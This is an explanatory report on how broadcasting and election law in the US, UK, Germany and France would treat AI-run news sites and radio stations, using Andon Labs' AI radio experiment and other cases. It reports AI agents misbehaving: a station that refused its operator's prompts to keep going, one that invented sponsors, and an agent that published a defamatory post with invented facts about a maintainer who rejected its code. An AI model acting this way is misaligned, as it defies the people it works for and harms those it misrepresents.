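A week after launch, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and the station's broadcasts filled with corporate jargon. By 14 January it was broadcasting the phrase "Stay in the manifest" 229 times a day. O'Brien (2026) reported in *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can’t be trusted alone* that the station also called its listeners "biological processors". When it could no longer afford music, it announced "an absolute digital blockade" and blamed corporate algorithms.

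Grok's output often mixed the model's working notes with its script. One segment was just the word "post". According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the station repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, which would be about 40,000 times. It also announced sponsors that did not exist. After a change of model in May, only about 3% of 5,404 generated messages contained anything to be spoken.

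Claude's station became political after an immigration officer shot Renee Good dead in Minneapolis. It condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. *4 AI Models Ran Their Own Radio Stations* (Ducrocq, 2026) quotes one broadcast that told listeners, "You still have TIME to refuse orders". On 4 March the station directed listeners to immigration justice organisations and declared, "This broadcast is over." Andon Labs tried to keep it going with automated messages of encouragement, but the model's replies grew more defiant. The station was running on Claude Haiku 4.5 at the time. The Decoder reported that it had apparently been more stable since it switched to Opus 4.7 in April.

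OpenAIR had no comparable trouble. It played carefully chosen music and named the producers. It mentioned real political figures or organisations an average of 1.3 times a day, while each of the other stations did so more than 100 times on several days.

These differences are weak evidence about which company's model would make the best broadcaster. Andon Labs ran only one station per company, changed the models along the way, and considered Claude's fixation on this particular shooting "probably arbitrary". Andon Labs also benefits from the publicity, because it wants to build organisations that run without humans. But the recordings are good evidence that identical instructions don't produce identical stations, and that an unattended station can go wrong for weeks, so a regulator would want to know who was monitoring it.

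### Control of an American station

In the US, the licensee must stay in control of the station. Section 310(d) of the Communications Act forbids anyone to transfer a licence, or control of the company that holds it, "to any person" unless the FCC first finds that the transfer serves the public interest. The act's definition of a person includes individuals, companies and other associations, but not software.

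The rule covers informal transfers as well as sales. The FCC's *Hearing Designation Order* (2026) explains that the commission looks at who sets a station's policies on programming, personnel and finances. A licensee may delegate the daily work in all three areas as long as it still sets the policies.

The order concerns three stations in El Paso, Texas. Their owner, Luz Maria Rygaard, had let a company called Pro Radio supply the programming and sell the advertising, with no written agreement until the FCC started asking questions. When the FCC told her to document her control, she sent 20 pages containing minutes of 11 programming meetings and nine undated engineering reports. The FCC's Media Bureau saw no evidence that any policies on programming, staff or money had ever existed. In January 2026 it sent the case to a hearing that could end with the stations losing their licences. The order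 also raised suspicions of hidden foreign control and misleading answers, and left all these questions to the hearing.

Suppose the engineer buys an FM station with the FCC's approval and connects the news agent to it. Letting the agent choose each day's stories is delegation, which the FCC allows. The engineer could show continuing control with written instructions that list permitted sources, banned subjects and spending limits. These instructions would be better evidence than Rygaard's 20 pages, especially if the engineer revised them when something went wrong. Andon Labs' prompt would be much weaker evidence, because telling a model to develop its own personality leaves most of the programming policy to the model.

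Even then, the engineer could argue that no transfer had taken place, since section 310(d) concerns transfers to a person and nobody else had gained control. The El Paso order does not settle this argument because it concerns whether Rygaard abdicated control to Pro Radio or its owner. The FCC would have to decide whether a licensee can violate the act by abandoning a station to software, a question it does not appear to have faced.

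The danger is more obvious if the engineer hires another company to run the agent. American stations often sell blocks of airtime to outside programmers. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* describes a 2015 settlement in which the FCC accepted such agreements as long as the licensee kept ultimate responsibility for programming, personnel and finances. If an AI company wrote the agent's instructions and held the bank account and the only password, the FCC could treat that company as controlling the station.

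Delaware's proposal to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously could further complicate licensing. Such a firm might count as a person under the Communications Act, but the FCC would still have to judge its character. For broadcasters, the FCC takes character to mean mainly truthfulness and reliability, which it would presumably have to assess by looking at the people who set the firm up.

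### An unattended transmitter

American stations have been able to operate "unattended" since 1995, but this does not settle whether a station run by an AI agent can hold a licence. The FCC's *Unattended Operation of Radio and Television Broadcast Stations*, an older question-and-answer sheet, defines the term as the absence of human monitoring of "the transmitter itself, not the entire station". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unattended station operation* (1995) allows it without prior approval where a station has highly stable equipment or automated monitoring.

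According to the sheet, if a transmitter malfunctions in a way that could cause interference, the station must correct the fault or switch the transmitter off within three hours, or within three minutes if the fault threatens life or property. A fully automated system can do this by itself. The station must also be able to receive and pass on emergency alerts, and its chief operator must inspect the logs every week.

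None of these rules concerns the script, so permission to run a transmitter unattended doesn't extend to the news. The engineer doesn't need such permission for the news, though, because no FCC rule requires a person to approve each programme. The sheet told stations that they still needed a main studio, but the FCC abolished that requirement and the associated staffing rule in 2017. An American station therefore needs a person to look at the transmitter's log once a week, but not to listen to its programmes.

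Much of radio already runs without anyone in the studio. In the Reuters Institute's *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?*, the head of a company that makes AI radio software said that under 30% of North American stations have more than four hours of live, locally hosted programming, though he has a commercial reason to stress this. Many stations fill the other hours with syndicated shows or links a presenter recorded earlier, and in both cases a person decided what to say.

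### Ofcom's tests

Ofcom may grant a licence only if it is satisfied that the applicant is a "fit and proper person" to hold it, and it must do all it can to remove a licensee that no longer is. It assesses the conduct of the person or company, which for an automated station would be the engineer or the engineer's company. Ofcom used this test in March 2022 to revoke the licence of RT, the Russian state-funded news channel.

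Ofcom withdrew the licence of CGTN, a Chinese state news channel, in February 2021 because the licence holder, Star China Media, distributed the channel in Britain but had no editorial responsibility for what it showed. Under British law, a television channel's provider is whoever has general control over which programmes it includes, even if someone else controls the content of each programme. The engineer, who built the system that selects everything, would probably pass this test, but a company that lent its name and licence to someone else's agent would probably fail it. Ofcom would presumably take a similar view of a radio station.

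Licensees must also have procedures for complying with Ofcom's rules, and radio stations must keep recordings of their output for 42 days in case Ofcom asks for them. An AI checker could be part of those procedures, but it probably could not be all of them, since somebody has to understand Ofcom's questions and change the system when Ofcom finds a breach.

In an April 2023 note on synthetic media, Ofcom reminded broadcasters that the Broadcasting Code, its rulebook for programmes, applies in the same way whatever technology they use, and that they remain responsible for the result. It did not ban synthetic presenters. Channel 4 used one to present an edition of its current-affairs programme *Dispatches* in October 2025, and told viewers at the end. Ofcom also plans to test whether language models can help it analyse news content at scale, according to RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast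 news* (2026).

The engineer may have more trouble finding a frequency. According to RadioToday's *Ofcom to offer more FM and AM radio licences* (2026), any new FM or AM station must be a community station, and Ofcom has no plans in the short to medium term to let new commercial stations use FM. British community stations must be non-profit and give local people opportunities to help operate and manage them. A fully automated station could hardly offer those opportunities. This participation rule is the closest British licensing comes to requiring human involvement, although its purpose is to benefit the community, not to ensure that someone checks the facts.

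Commercial digital stations have no such duty. Ofcom is still licensing small local digital networks, each carrying several stations, in areas without one. An automated station could apply for a digital programme licence and rent space on one of these networks.

### Germany: people behind the company

Under Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an applicant for a private broadcasting licence must be a natural or legal person based in Germany or elsewhere in the European Economic Area. Apart from residence, an individual must meet much the same conditions as a news site's responsible person, such as full legal capacity. If a company applies, its legal representatives must meet these personal conditions.

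That last requirement would exclude a company with no humans in charge, even if it were a legal person under Delaware law. The treaty does not require the representatives to choose the programmes.

Applicants must also give reason to expect they will obey the law. Before the first broadcast, a German regulator could use this condition to ask how an unattended station would meet the treaty's duty of care for news. An applicant who proposed no checks would have a weak case for a licence.

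### Which Andon broadcasts would have endangered a licence?

Andon FM streamed online and had no broadcasting licence. The table applies the main American and British rules to what it broadcast, except those on political balance and candidates' airtime.

| Broadcast | On a licensed US station | On a licensed UK station |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclone's death toll, followed by "Timber" | Tasteless but lawful | Possible breach of the rules on offence |
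| Calls to refuse orders | Protected political speech | Mainly a question of impartiality |
| The "digital blockade" | Probably outside the hoax rule | Possible breach if it materially misled listeners |
| The $45 sponsorship | Lawful if the station identified the sponsor | Lawful if the station made clear that it was advertising |
| Invented sponsors | No payment to disclose | Possibly misleading |
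| The same weather message every three minutes | Lawful | Lawful, unless the licence promised something else |
| "This broadcast is over" | A problem if the station then went silent | A problem if the station then went silent |

American rules are lenient because the First Amendment and the Communications Act both restrict the FCC's power over content. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, has nevertheless warned stations that their licences oblige them to avoid news distortion and hoaxes, according to Talkers' *FCC Chair Carr Threatens Media Over “Fake Polls”*. The hoax rule covers false reports of a crime or catastrophe that the licensee knows to be false and that cause substantial public harm. The news distortion policy requires a deliberate attempt to mislead. Both depend on knowledge or intent, so they have the same gap as the actual malice standard when the licensee never listens to the station's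 output.

Sponsorship is a greater risk. The law firm Wiley's *Radio Broadcasters Cautioned by FCC Enforcement Bureau About Disclosure Obligations* explains that Section 317 of the Communications Act requires stations to tell listeners when they have broadcast something in exchange for money or anything else of value. A licensee must use reasonable diligence to find out about such payments, so ignorance is a weaker excuse here. If an agent with its own email account and a profit target accepted $45 to praise a product during its regular on-air talk, the engineer would have to explain why nobody was checking for such payments.

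An American station that stops broadcasting must notify the FCC within ten days and get permission to stay silent for more than 30 days. Its licence expires after 12 months off the air. An engineer who never listens to the station might miss the ten-day deadline without realising it.

A station's filings could put its licence at greater risk than anything it broadcasts. The FCC licenses tens of thousands of stations and relies heavily on what they report about themselves. In the El Paso case, the parties first said Pro Radio's programming began in November 2021, although the company did not exist until August 2022. They called this a typographical error, but the bureau thought it might be part of a fabricated story. A language model can easily produce a wrong date like that. FCC rules also forbid incorrect material statements if the licensee had no reasonable basis for believing them, so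 an engineer who let the agent complete the station's filings without checking them could violate the rules without intending to deceive anyone.

Ofcom has more power over content. It reserves penalties such as fines and revocation for breaches that are serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless. Repetition is enough, so Ofcom would not have to prove what the licensee knew about any particular broadcast. Pairing news of a disaster with a pop song once would probably lead to a published finding at most. A station that kept doing it after Ofcom complained would risk its licence, and an agent that broadcasts all day can repeat a mistake quickly.

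### AI presenters on real stations

Licensed broadcasters have so far automated much less than Andon Labs did. In 2023 KBFF, a music station in Portland, Oregon, began using an AI copy of midday host Ashley Elzinga's voice for some segments of her show, which she had already been recording in advance. RadioInsight called KBFF the first station in the world with an AI DJ. The FCC does not appear to have objected.

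The trade blog Media Confidential (2025) reported that an executive order in December 2025 directed the FCC to consider a national standard for disclosing AI-generated content, which could override state rules on on-air disclaimers. Such a standard would require stations to tell listeners when content is AI-generated, but it would not affect who could hold a licence.

In October 2024, OFF Radio Kraków, a channel of the Polish public broadcaster Radio Kraków, relaunched with three AI-generated presenters aimed at young listeners. Some weeks earlier it had stopped working with about a dozen contributors. One of the first programmes was an "interview" with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012. Mateusz Demski, one of the dropped journalists, published an open letter, and thousands signed a petition against replacing people with AI. Marcin Pulit, Radio Kraków's editor-in-chief, denied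 that the contributors had been dropped because of AI and said that the channel had almost no listeners. He had planned to run the experiment for up to three months but ended it after about a week.

Polish law exempts public broadcasters from the licences that private stations need, so the channel had no licence to lose. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister for digital affairs, called for legislation on AI, but the broadcasting regulator does not appear to have imposed any penalty. Public anger ended the broadcasts quickly because Pulit was a known editor with the power to stop them. Listeners to an anonymous stream would have had nobody to petition.

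Australia's case is a better test of licensing because it involved a commercial broadcaster. In November 2024, CADA, a Sydney music station owned by the Australian Radio Network (ARN), began a four-hour weekday show presented by Thy, an AI creation whose voice and appearance were modelled on an employee in ARN's finance department. Most listeners had no way of knowing that Thy was AI until April 2025, when journalists started asking who Thy was. The Australian Communications and Media Authority responded that no specific rule restricted AI in broadcast content or required stations to disclose it. ARN had not broken its licence conditions by using Thy, and the regulator took no action over the lack of disclosure.

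Voice actors objected mainly to the secrecy. CADA's months without a label also cast doubt on surveys that ask people how much AI they hear, because people can only report the AI they recognise. Coats (2026), in *Study*, reported that 10% of recent AM and FM listeners said they had come across fully AI-generated content there, the lowest figure for any of 17 media. The true share could be higher.

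No regulator appears to have announced a licence in 2025 or 2026 for a station whose content is mainly the work of an agent. Demand may be low, since streaming such a station online costs much less. Some stations could also be making the change unannounced, since a US licensee can replace its presenters with software without asking the FCC, provided that it keeps control.

The FCC, Ofcom and Germany's regulators have no general ban on fully automated stations. British community radio comes closest, because local people must be able to take part. Elsewhere the law requires a licensee who is responsible for the station, but it doesn't require anyone to listen to the output. A licensed station must still tell the regulator who controls it before its first broadcast, so an operator like the one behind The Wire by Acutus could not lawfully put the same material on FM without disclosing this to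 the FCC.

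## How do political-balance rules apply to an automated outlet?

If the engineer's news agent moves from the web to FM radio, it also becomes subject to rules on political balance, most of which apply only to broadcasters. Newspapers and websites may take sides, so the engineer could instruct the website's agent to support the mayor's re-election in every article without having to give the other candidates any space.

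American constitutional law treats broadcasters and newspapers differently. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court let the government make stations broadcast replies from people they had attacked, largely because there were not enough frequencies for everyone. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. An online station uses no broadcast frequency, so US balance rules do not apply to it, even if it sounds exactly like an FM station.

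Ofcom judges the political balance of programmes after they air, the FCC mostly waits for a candidate to request airtime, and France's regulator, Arcom, looks at a station's output over months.

### Due impartiality in the UK

The Communications Act 2003 requires broadcast news to be reported with due accuracy and due impartiality, and Ofcom's Broadcasting Code sets out the details. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. A station doesn't have to divide its time equally or represent every argument, and it can choose its own method as long as the result complies.

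All licensed stations must present news with due impartiality. Television and national radio must also be duly impartial in other programmes about political controversy or current public policy. Outside the news, local stations need only avoid giving undue prominence to particular views. This lighter duty would normally apply to a small digital station, the engineer's most realistic British option.

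Stations must also exclude the political opinions of "the person providing the service". Ofcom takes this to mean the licensee, company officers and people with editorial responsibility, but not an ordinary presenter. Suppose an AI presenter denounces a planned bypass. If the engineer told it to oppose the bypass, Ofcom could reasonably treat the opinion as the engineer's. If the model produced the opinion unprompted, the engineer could deny sharing it, but would still have to meet the other impartiality rules.

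Two recent judgments concern GB News, a channel that employs politicians as presenters. Ofcom's code bars politicians from reading the news in news programmes unless exceptional circumstances justify it. Ofcom found that GB News had broken the impartiality rules in two programmes hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP. The High Court quashed both decisions in February 2025. According to Ofcom's summary (2025), the court held that a programme cannot be news and current affairs at the same time, and that the ban covers only news programmes. News that a politician reads in other programmes comes under the general duty of due impartiality. Ofcom kept the wording of the ban but revised its guidance.

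An AI presenter is not a politician, so the ban does not apply to it, but the judgment still matters to an automated station. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *High Court quashes Ofcom’s decisions against GB News* interprets the judgment as requiring Ofcom to analyse each case in context. On that reading, Ofcom would have to examine the content of a bulletin before finding it partial, and could not rely only on a test in which the model that wrote it had leaned left.

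GB News lost the second case, on 4 December 2026. Ofcom had fined the channel £100,000 for giving Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, a "mostly uncontested platform" in an hour of audience questions broadcast in February 2024. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that the channel had intended the programme as the first of a series with different party leaders. It said that Labour had put its appearance on hold when Ofcom announced an investigation. Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that the channel should have made other arrangements: "There was no plan B." GB News is considering an appeal.

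The engineer's agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it interviews one party leader on Monday and schedules another for Thursday. If the second leader cancels, the station has to represent that side another way. Under Ofcom's guidance, an unanswered invitation isn't enough, but the station can summarise the missing side's public statements or put its arguments to the other guests. An agent could do this within seconds, probably faster than a producer, but somebody has to build a check that detects the cancellation and flags it to the agent as a balance problem.

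The station also could not rely on having aired the opposite view at another time. In a case about RT, published on the legal database BAILII, the Divisional Court held that other programmes count towards balance only if they form a clearly linked series. They must also be reasonably accessible to the same audience. In Ofcom's example, a single programme at 3 a.m. is most unlikely to balance one at 8 p.m.

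Some critics think Ofcom enforces these rules too weakly. In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (2026), the media professor Steven Barnett discusses an October hearing at which an MP asked Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, about leniency toward GB News. Cheshire suggested that two of its critics set up "a left-wing version of GB News". Someone could use agents to launch a station for every political party at little cost, but the code requires due impartiality from each service, and a listener who hears only one of these stations gets only one side.

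Enforcement is also slow. The Sunak programme drew more than 500 complaints (Stanley, 2026, *A fine old mess*), and a general election took place before Ofcom decided on the penalty. The court's ruling came almost 34 months after the broadcast. A station that publishes around the clock could influence several elections in that time.

### Equal opportunities in the United States

The fairness doctrine, which the FCC adopted in 1949, imposed a broader duty on American stations. They had to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. The FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, partly because it thought the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy, so a station can now argue for one side of an issue without presenting the other.

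The main surviving duty is in Section 315 of the Communications Act, which requires a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its facilities to offer an equal opportunity to all other candidates for the same office. Only an appearance by the candidate, in voice or picture, counts as a use. An AI presenter could therefore praise a mayor running for re-election at length without giving anyone a right to reply, but even a short clip of the mayor's own voice might entitle every rival to airtime.

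Congress created exemptions in 1959 for genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. January guidance from the FCC (2026) lists three questions for deciding whether a programme is a genuine news interview: whether it is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether its makers choose content, guests and format for newsworthiness or for partisan purposes. The guidance addresses television, but the law firm Wiley's *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026) notes that it appears to apply equally to radio.

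An automated station could easily meet the first two conditions. The third depends on purpose, and software presumably has none, so the FCC would have to look for the engineer's. If the agent scores every item for newsworthiness, as RuntimeWire's does, the scores would be evidence in the engineer's favour, but a prompt telling it to help the mayor would be equally good evidence against the engineer. The case is harder if the model consistently rates one party's candidates as more newsworthy without being told to, because the engineer had no partisan purpose but could hardly claim to have exercised news judgement.

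The FCC's guidance has already changed what broadcasters air. Stephen Colbert said CBS had told him not to broadcast an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, but CBS denied this. The interview went on YouTube and drew more than 9.4 million views, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*. The equal-opportunities rule does not apply to YouTube. The FCC then investigated ABC's talk show *The View* over its interview with Talarico. ABC maintains that a 2002 FCC decision already exempts the programme (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over ‘The View’*). The show has nevertheless booked fewer candidates since February, according to Tani (2026) in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*.

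A cautious operator could go further and tell the agent never to put a candidate on the air. This would be lawful and cheap for most stations, although commercial stations must give candidates for federal office reasonable access. But listeners would learn less about the people on their ballot.

The Constitution limits how far the FCC can go in regulating broadcasters. In November 2026 a federal judge blocked it from reviewing ABC's licences early, agreeing with the network that the Trump administration was chilling its speech, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026). The ruling left the equal-opportunities rule in place.

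### France: counting politicians, then everyone else

French broadcasters have counted politicians' speaking time for decades. Outside election campaigns, the president and government get about a third of it, and stations divide the rest among parties according to their standing with voters. Arcom, the broadcasting regulator, checks the totals over a period, so one long interview is not a breach if the station gives others enough time later in that period.

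In February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on a complaint by Reporters Without Borders about CNews, a news channel that its critics consider right-wing. The court held that Arcom must go further and take account of the views expressed by everyone who takes part in programmes, including presenters, columnists and guests who hold no office. In July 2024 Arcom responded that it would look for a manifest and lasting imbalance, judging by the variety of subjects, the diversity of speakers and the range of viewpoints.

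Before the ruling, an AI presenter could have argued for one party all day without adding to any politician's total. Such commentary now counts towards the assessment of the station. But Arcom does not require stations to classify every speaker by party, and an operator who had an agent do so would have to deal with EU data protection law, which treats people's political opinions as especially sensitive information.

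### A request for six minutes

Suppose the engineer owns a licensed American FM station. On a Monday morning, 15 days before a local election, the mayor, who is running for re-election, phones in during a music show. The agent puts the call on the air and chats with the mayor for six minutes about road repairs. A rival candidate hears about the call and asks for the same airtime.

The agent must first recognize that the mayor is a candidate. It may have correctly identified the caller as the mayor but treated the conversation as local news. The election office's candidate list would solve this, but someone has to load it and keep it up to date.

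The FCC then requires the station to record the free airtime "as soon as possible" in its political file, which is online and open to the public. An agent could do this within minutes. But if it didn't recognize that the mayor was a candidate, it would make no entry, and rivals who hadn't been listening might never learn of their right.

The rival has one week from the day of the broadcast to make the request, so the deadline is the following Monday. The station does not have to invite anyone. The rival has to show that both of them are legally qualified candidates for the same office, which an agent could probably check against official lists.

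The next decision is whether the call was exempt as a news interview. The music show is regularly scheduled and the station controls it, but a call that the agent happened to answer is weak evidence of news judgement. The engineer could ask the FCC for a ruling, but one might not arrive before the election. No FCC rule forbids an agent to make the decision, but a person needs to make it because a refusal can lead to a complaint, and the FCC will want the licensee to explain the reasons. The January guidance quotes the FCC's statement that licensees "remain ultimately responsible" for deciding to air a programme.

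If the call was not exempt, the rival is entitled to comparable time and placement. The time must offer a similar potential audience, so six minutes at 3 a.m. would not qualify. It must also be free, since the mayor paid nothing. The agent can work out a suitable slot from the schedule and the audience figures.

Section 315 forbids the station, and therefore its agent, to censor the rival candidate's use of this time. Many operators would sensibly give an agent a filter that cuts off callers who insult people or make unsupported accusations. Using that filter here could break the law, so the engineer would need to switch it off for this caller. In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a station is not liable for defamation in a candidate's broadcast that it had no power to censor.

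The same six minutes would have different consequences in the other two countries.

| | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rival have a right to six minutes? | To comparable time, on request, unless the call was exempt | No, but in an election item about the area, the station must offer candidates with significant support a chance to take part | No, but the station must treat candidates fairly over the campaign |
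| What starts the process? | The rival's request within a week | The station's own duty, then usually a complaint | The station's own duty and Arcom's monitoring |
| What record matters most? | The political file | The recording of the programme | The running total of speaking time |
| What has to be judged? | Whether the call was genuine news | Whether the coverage was duly impartial | Whether candidates' shares were fair |

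### Political slant in language models

An operator who wants balance has to consider the model as well as its instructions. Experiments have found political slant in language models, though mostly in their answers to questions rather than in the news they select.

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, is the largest study of how people perceive political slant in these models' answers. They gave 24 models 30 political questions, and 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of the answers. On 18 of the questions, respondents, including both Democrats and Republicans, saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. When the researchers told a model to be neutral, people rated its answers as less slanted.

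This is good evidence about perception, which matters to a station that wants listeners from both parties. It is weaker evidence about bias, because a model that correctly states a fact one party gets wrong can appear to favour the other.

AI companies have tried to measure slant without relying on public opinion. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily charged. It scored the answers for faults such as expressing a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than its predecessors, and emotionally charged prompts produced the most bias. In November 2025 Anthropic compared answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political positions. Its Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides evenly in 95% of pairs, compared with 97% for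 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

Both companies were testing their own products, and Anthropic used one of its own models as the main judge, although it ranked two competing models above its own. All of these models have since been replaced. The results suggest that developers can reduce slant in answers and that slant varies a lot between models. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could therefore unintentionally change the political slant of a station's output.

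Evidence on AI news summaries is more about errors than left-right slant. In 2025 the EBU and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists checked accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, among other things, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Presenting a politician's opinion as fact is an impartiality problem whichever party benefits, but the study did not show that the mistakes favoured one side.

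*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), by Mohammad Aflah Khan and colleagues, comes closest to testing an editor's work. They tested 12 models from six companies on tasks that included choosing between news articles, and varied the source attributed to each item. Several models strongly preferred certain sources. This preference could outweigh an article's content, and it persisted even when the researchers told the models to ignore the source. This is a serious concern for an assignment-editor agent, which makes such choices hundreds of times a day. Telling a model to be neutral helped with answers in the Westwood study, but it may not be enough when an agent selects articles.

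None of these experiments followed an outlet for months, and a slant in story selection can be too small to detect in one day's output. Suppose an agent publishes ten stories a day that each criticise one of two equally blameworthy parties, and it picks the first party 55% of the time. Even a fair agent would produce an uneven split on three days out of four, so a single day's count wouldn't reveal the slant. Over 90 days, the expected totals are 495 and 405. If the choices were independent, a fair agent would produce a gap that large only about once in 370 such periods. But real stories come in clusters, because one scandal can generate 20 articles, so an auditor would need more data than this to be sure.

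### Balance by counting

The best argument for automated editors is that their political balance is easier to measure and correct. A human editor can lean slightly to one side for years without knowing it, and few human newsrooms keep the records needed to detect this. An agent keeps a log of every story it considered, including the ones it rejected, and another program can tally the airtime, speakers and subjects every night. The engineer could then instruct the agent to correct any drift before a regulator noticed.

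Counting would help most where regulators judge totals, as they do under French speaking-time rules. British local radio is fairly similar, because the rule on undue prominence applies to a station's programmes as a whole.

But someone has to decide what to count. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites a Media Research Center report that late-night shows hosted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials in the second half of 2025. The centre is conservative, but the imbalance is so large that the group's politics hardly matter. Even so, the count omits how many Republicans the shows invited and whether the hosts challenged the Democrats who came.

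Giving each side equal time can also make coverage worse. Ofcom considers the basic science of man-made global warming broadly settled, so a station need not find an opponent each time it mentions the subject, but an agent instructed to equalise airtime would find one anyway. The guidance also warns presenters against including opposing views only to dismiss them. A program that counted words would count such a segment as airtime for the side it ridiculed.

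Broadcasters could also game the count of speaking time. In November 2025 Reporters Without Borders accused CNews of making up for some parties' lack of speaking time by airing them in the middle of the night. Arcom replied that it had found no circumvention of the rules. An agent with targets for both total minutes and audience size would have a strong incentive to schedule some parties overnight, and might do so without the operator noticing.

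A language model can count and also judge context, and it may soon judge context more consistently than a tired producer. It could flag a dismissive interview or a settled question. But if the same model selects the stories and checks them for balance, the check may have the same slant as the selection. It is probably safest to use the counts as an alarm, with software reporting that one party's share of coverage has changed and a person working out whether the news or the agent caused the change.

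### Advocacy that looks like news

Balance rules do not stop a website from campaigning. Readers therefore need to know who is paying, but the law requires disclosure only in certain cases. American law is particularly weak in cases like The Wire by Acutus, whose articles matched the interests of a public relations firm's clients.

The duty to identify sponsors on American radio does not cover websites. Federal election law requires political committees to put a disclaimer on their own public websites, so a super PAC that openly ran a news site would have to disclose its role there. A public relations firm that published the same articles on its own site generally would not, unless it was acting as a political committee itself. A super PAC must report its payments to a consulting firm, but usually not the firm's payments to others.

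Election law also exempts the cost of news stories and commentary from its spending rules when no party, committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The exemption covers websites, and regulators decide whether it applies by asking whether the outlet is a press organisation and is acting as one. That test does not clearly require human journalists, so an automated site could claim the exemption, though a site that existed only to help one candidate would have trouble qualifying.

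Most of Acutus's political articles concerned legislation rather than candidates, so these rules are less likely to apply to them. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act covers paid contacts with officials but does not require anyone to disclose a campaign that only urges the public to press those officials. Consumer protection law forbids advertisements disguised as news, but it is aimed at the marketing of products, and an article against a bill is political speech.

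Foreign money brings stricter duties. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. The "agent" in the act's name is a person or organisation, so the duty would fall on whoever ran the software. The act exempts genuine American news organisations that are at least 80% American-owned and not controlled by a foreign principal. In 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company to publish political videos. An automated site would need far less money, so there would be fewer payments to trace. In February 2025 the Justice Department limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes prosecution of a covert news site less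 likely.

The UK requires paid online political adverts, and some unpaid material from parties, candidates and registered campaigners, to carry an imprint naming the promoter and whoever the promoter is acting for. Since July 2025 it has also required people to register political influence work directed by a foreign power. An independent site that campaigns on its owner's behalf and buys no adverts could fall outside both rules.

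EU law goes furthest, with a regulation that has required political advertising to carry a label and identify its sponsor since October 2025. The regulation covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections. Editorial content is exempt if someone holds editorial responsibility for it and no third party has paid for it. An operator who sold favourable coverage of a bill would therefore have to label the articles as political advertising, even if they already carried the AI Act's "AI" label.

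Software can apply the AI label more easily than the sponsor label. The operator can set up the AI label once for every page, but an agent writing about a bill can name the article's sponsor only if someone has told it there is one.

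## What happens when nobody can be found behind the outlet?

So far the pharmacist has known that the engineer ran the site. If the site names nobody, the pharmacist may have a good claim but no one to collect damages from.

Letters to an outlet can go unanswered for several reasons. The operator may be hiding, like whoever ran The Wire by Acutus, though hidden operators usually leave traces with the companies they pay. The operator may be abroad, as BNN Breaking apparently was when Dave Fanning sued it at a Hong Kong address, and then the operator's name may be easy to find but of little use. Or somebody may have left an agent running without claiming it, perhaps without knowing what it has published. That person may never have tried to hide, but no person is reading the complaints.

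### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice.

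The agent's post of about 1,100 words contained invented facts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. Ars Technica's retracted article about the dispute misquoted Shambaugh, but there he had an editor to complain to. The agent published an apology, but its original post stayed up.

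MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for operating AI agents. Shambaugh asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. According to GitHub's records, MJ Rathbun worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This suggests that software was doing the work, but a person could still have sent it an instruction.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and described the agent as a social experiment. They had told it to blog often and usually let it answer people on its own. When it reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

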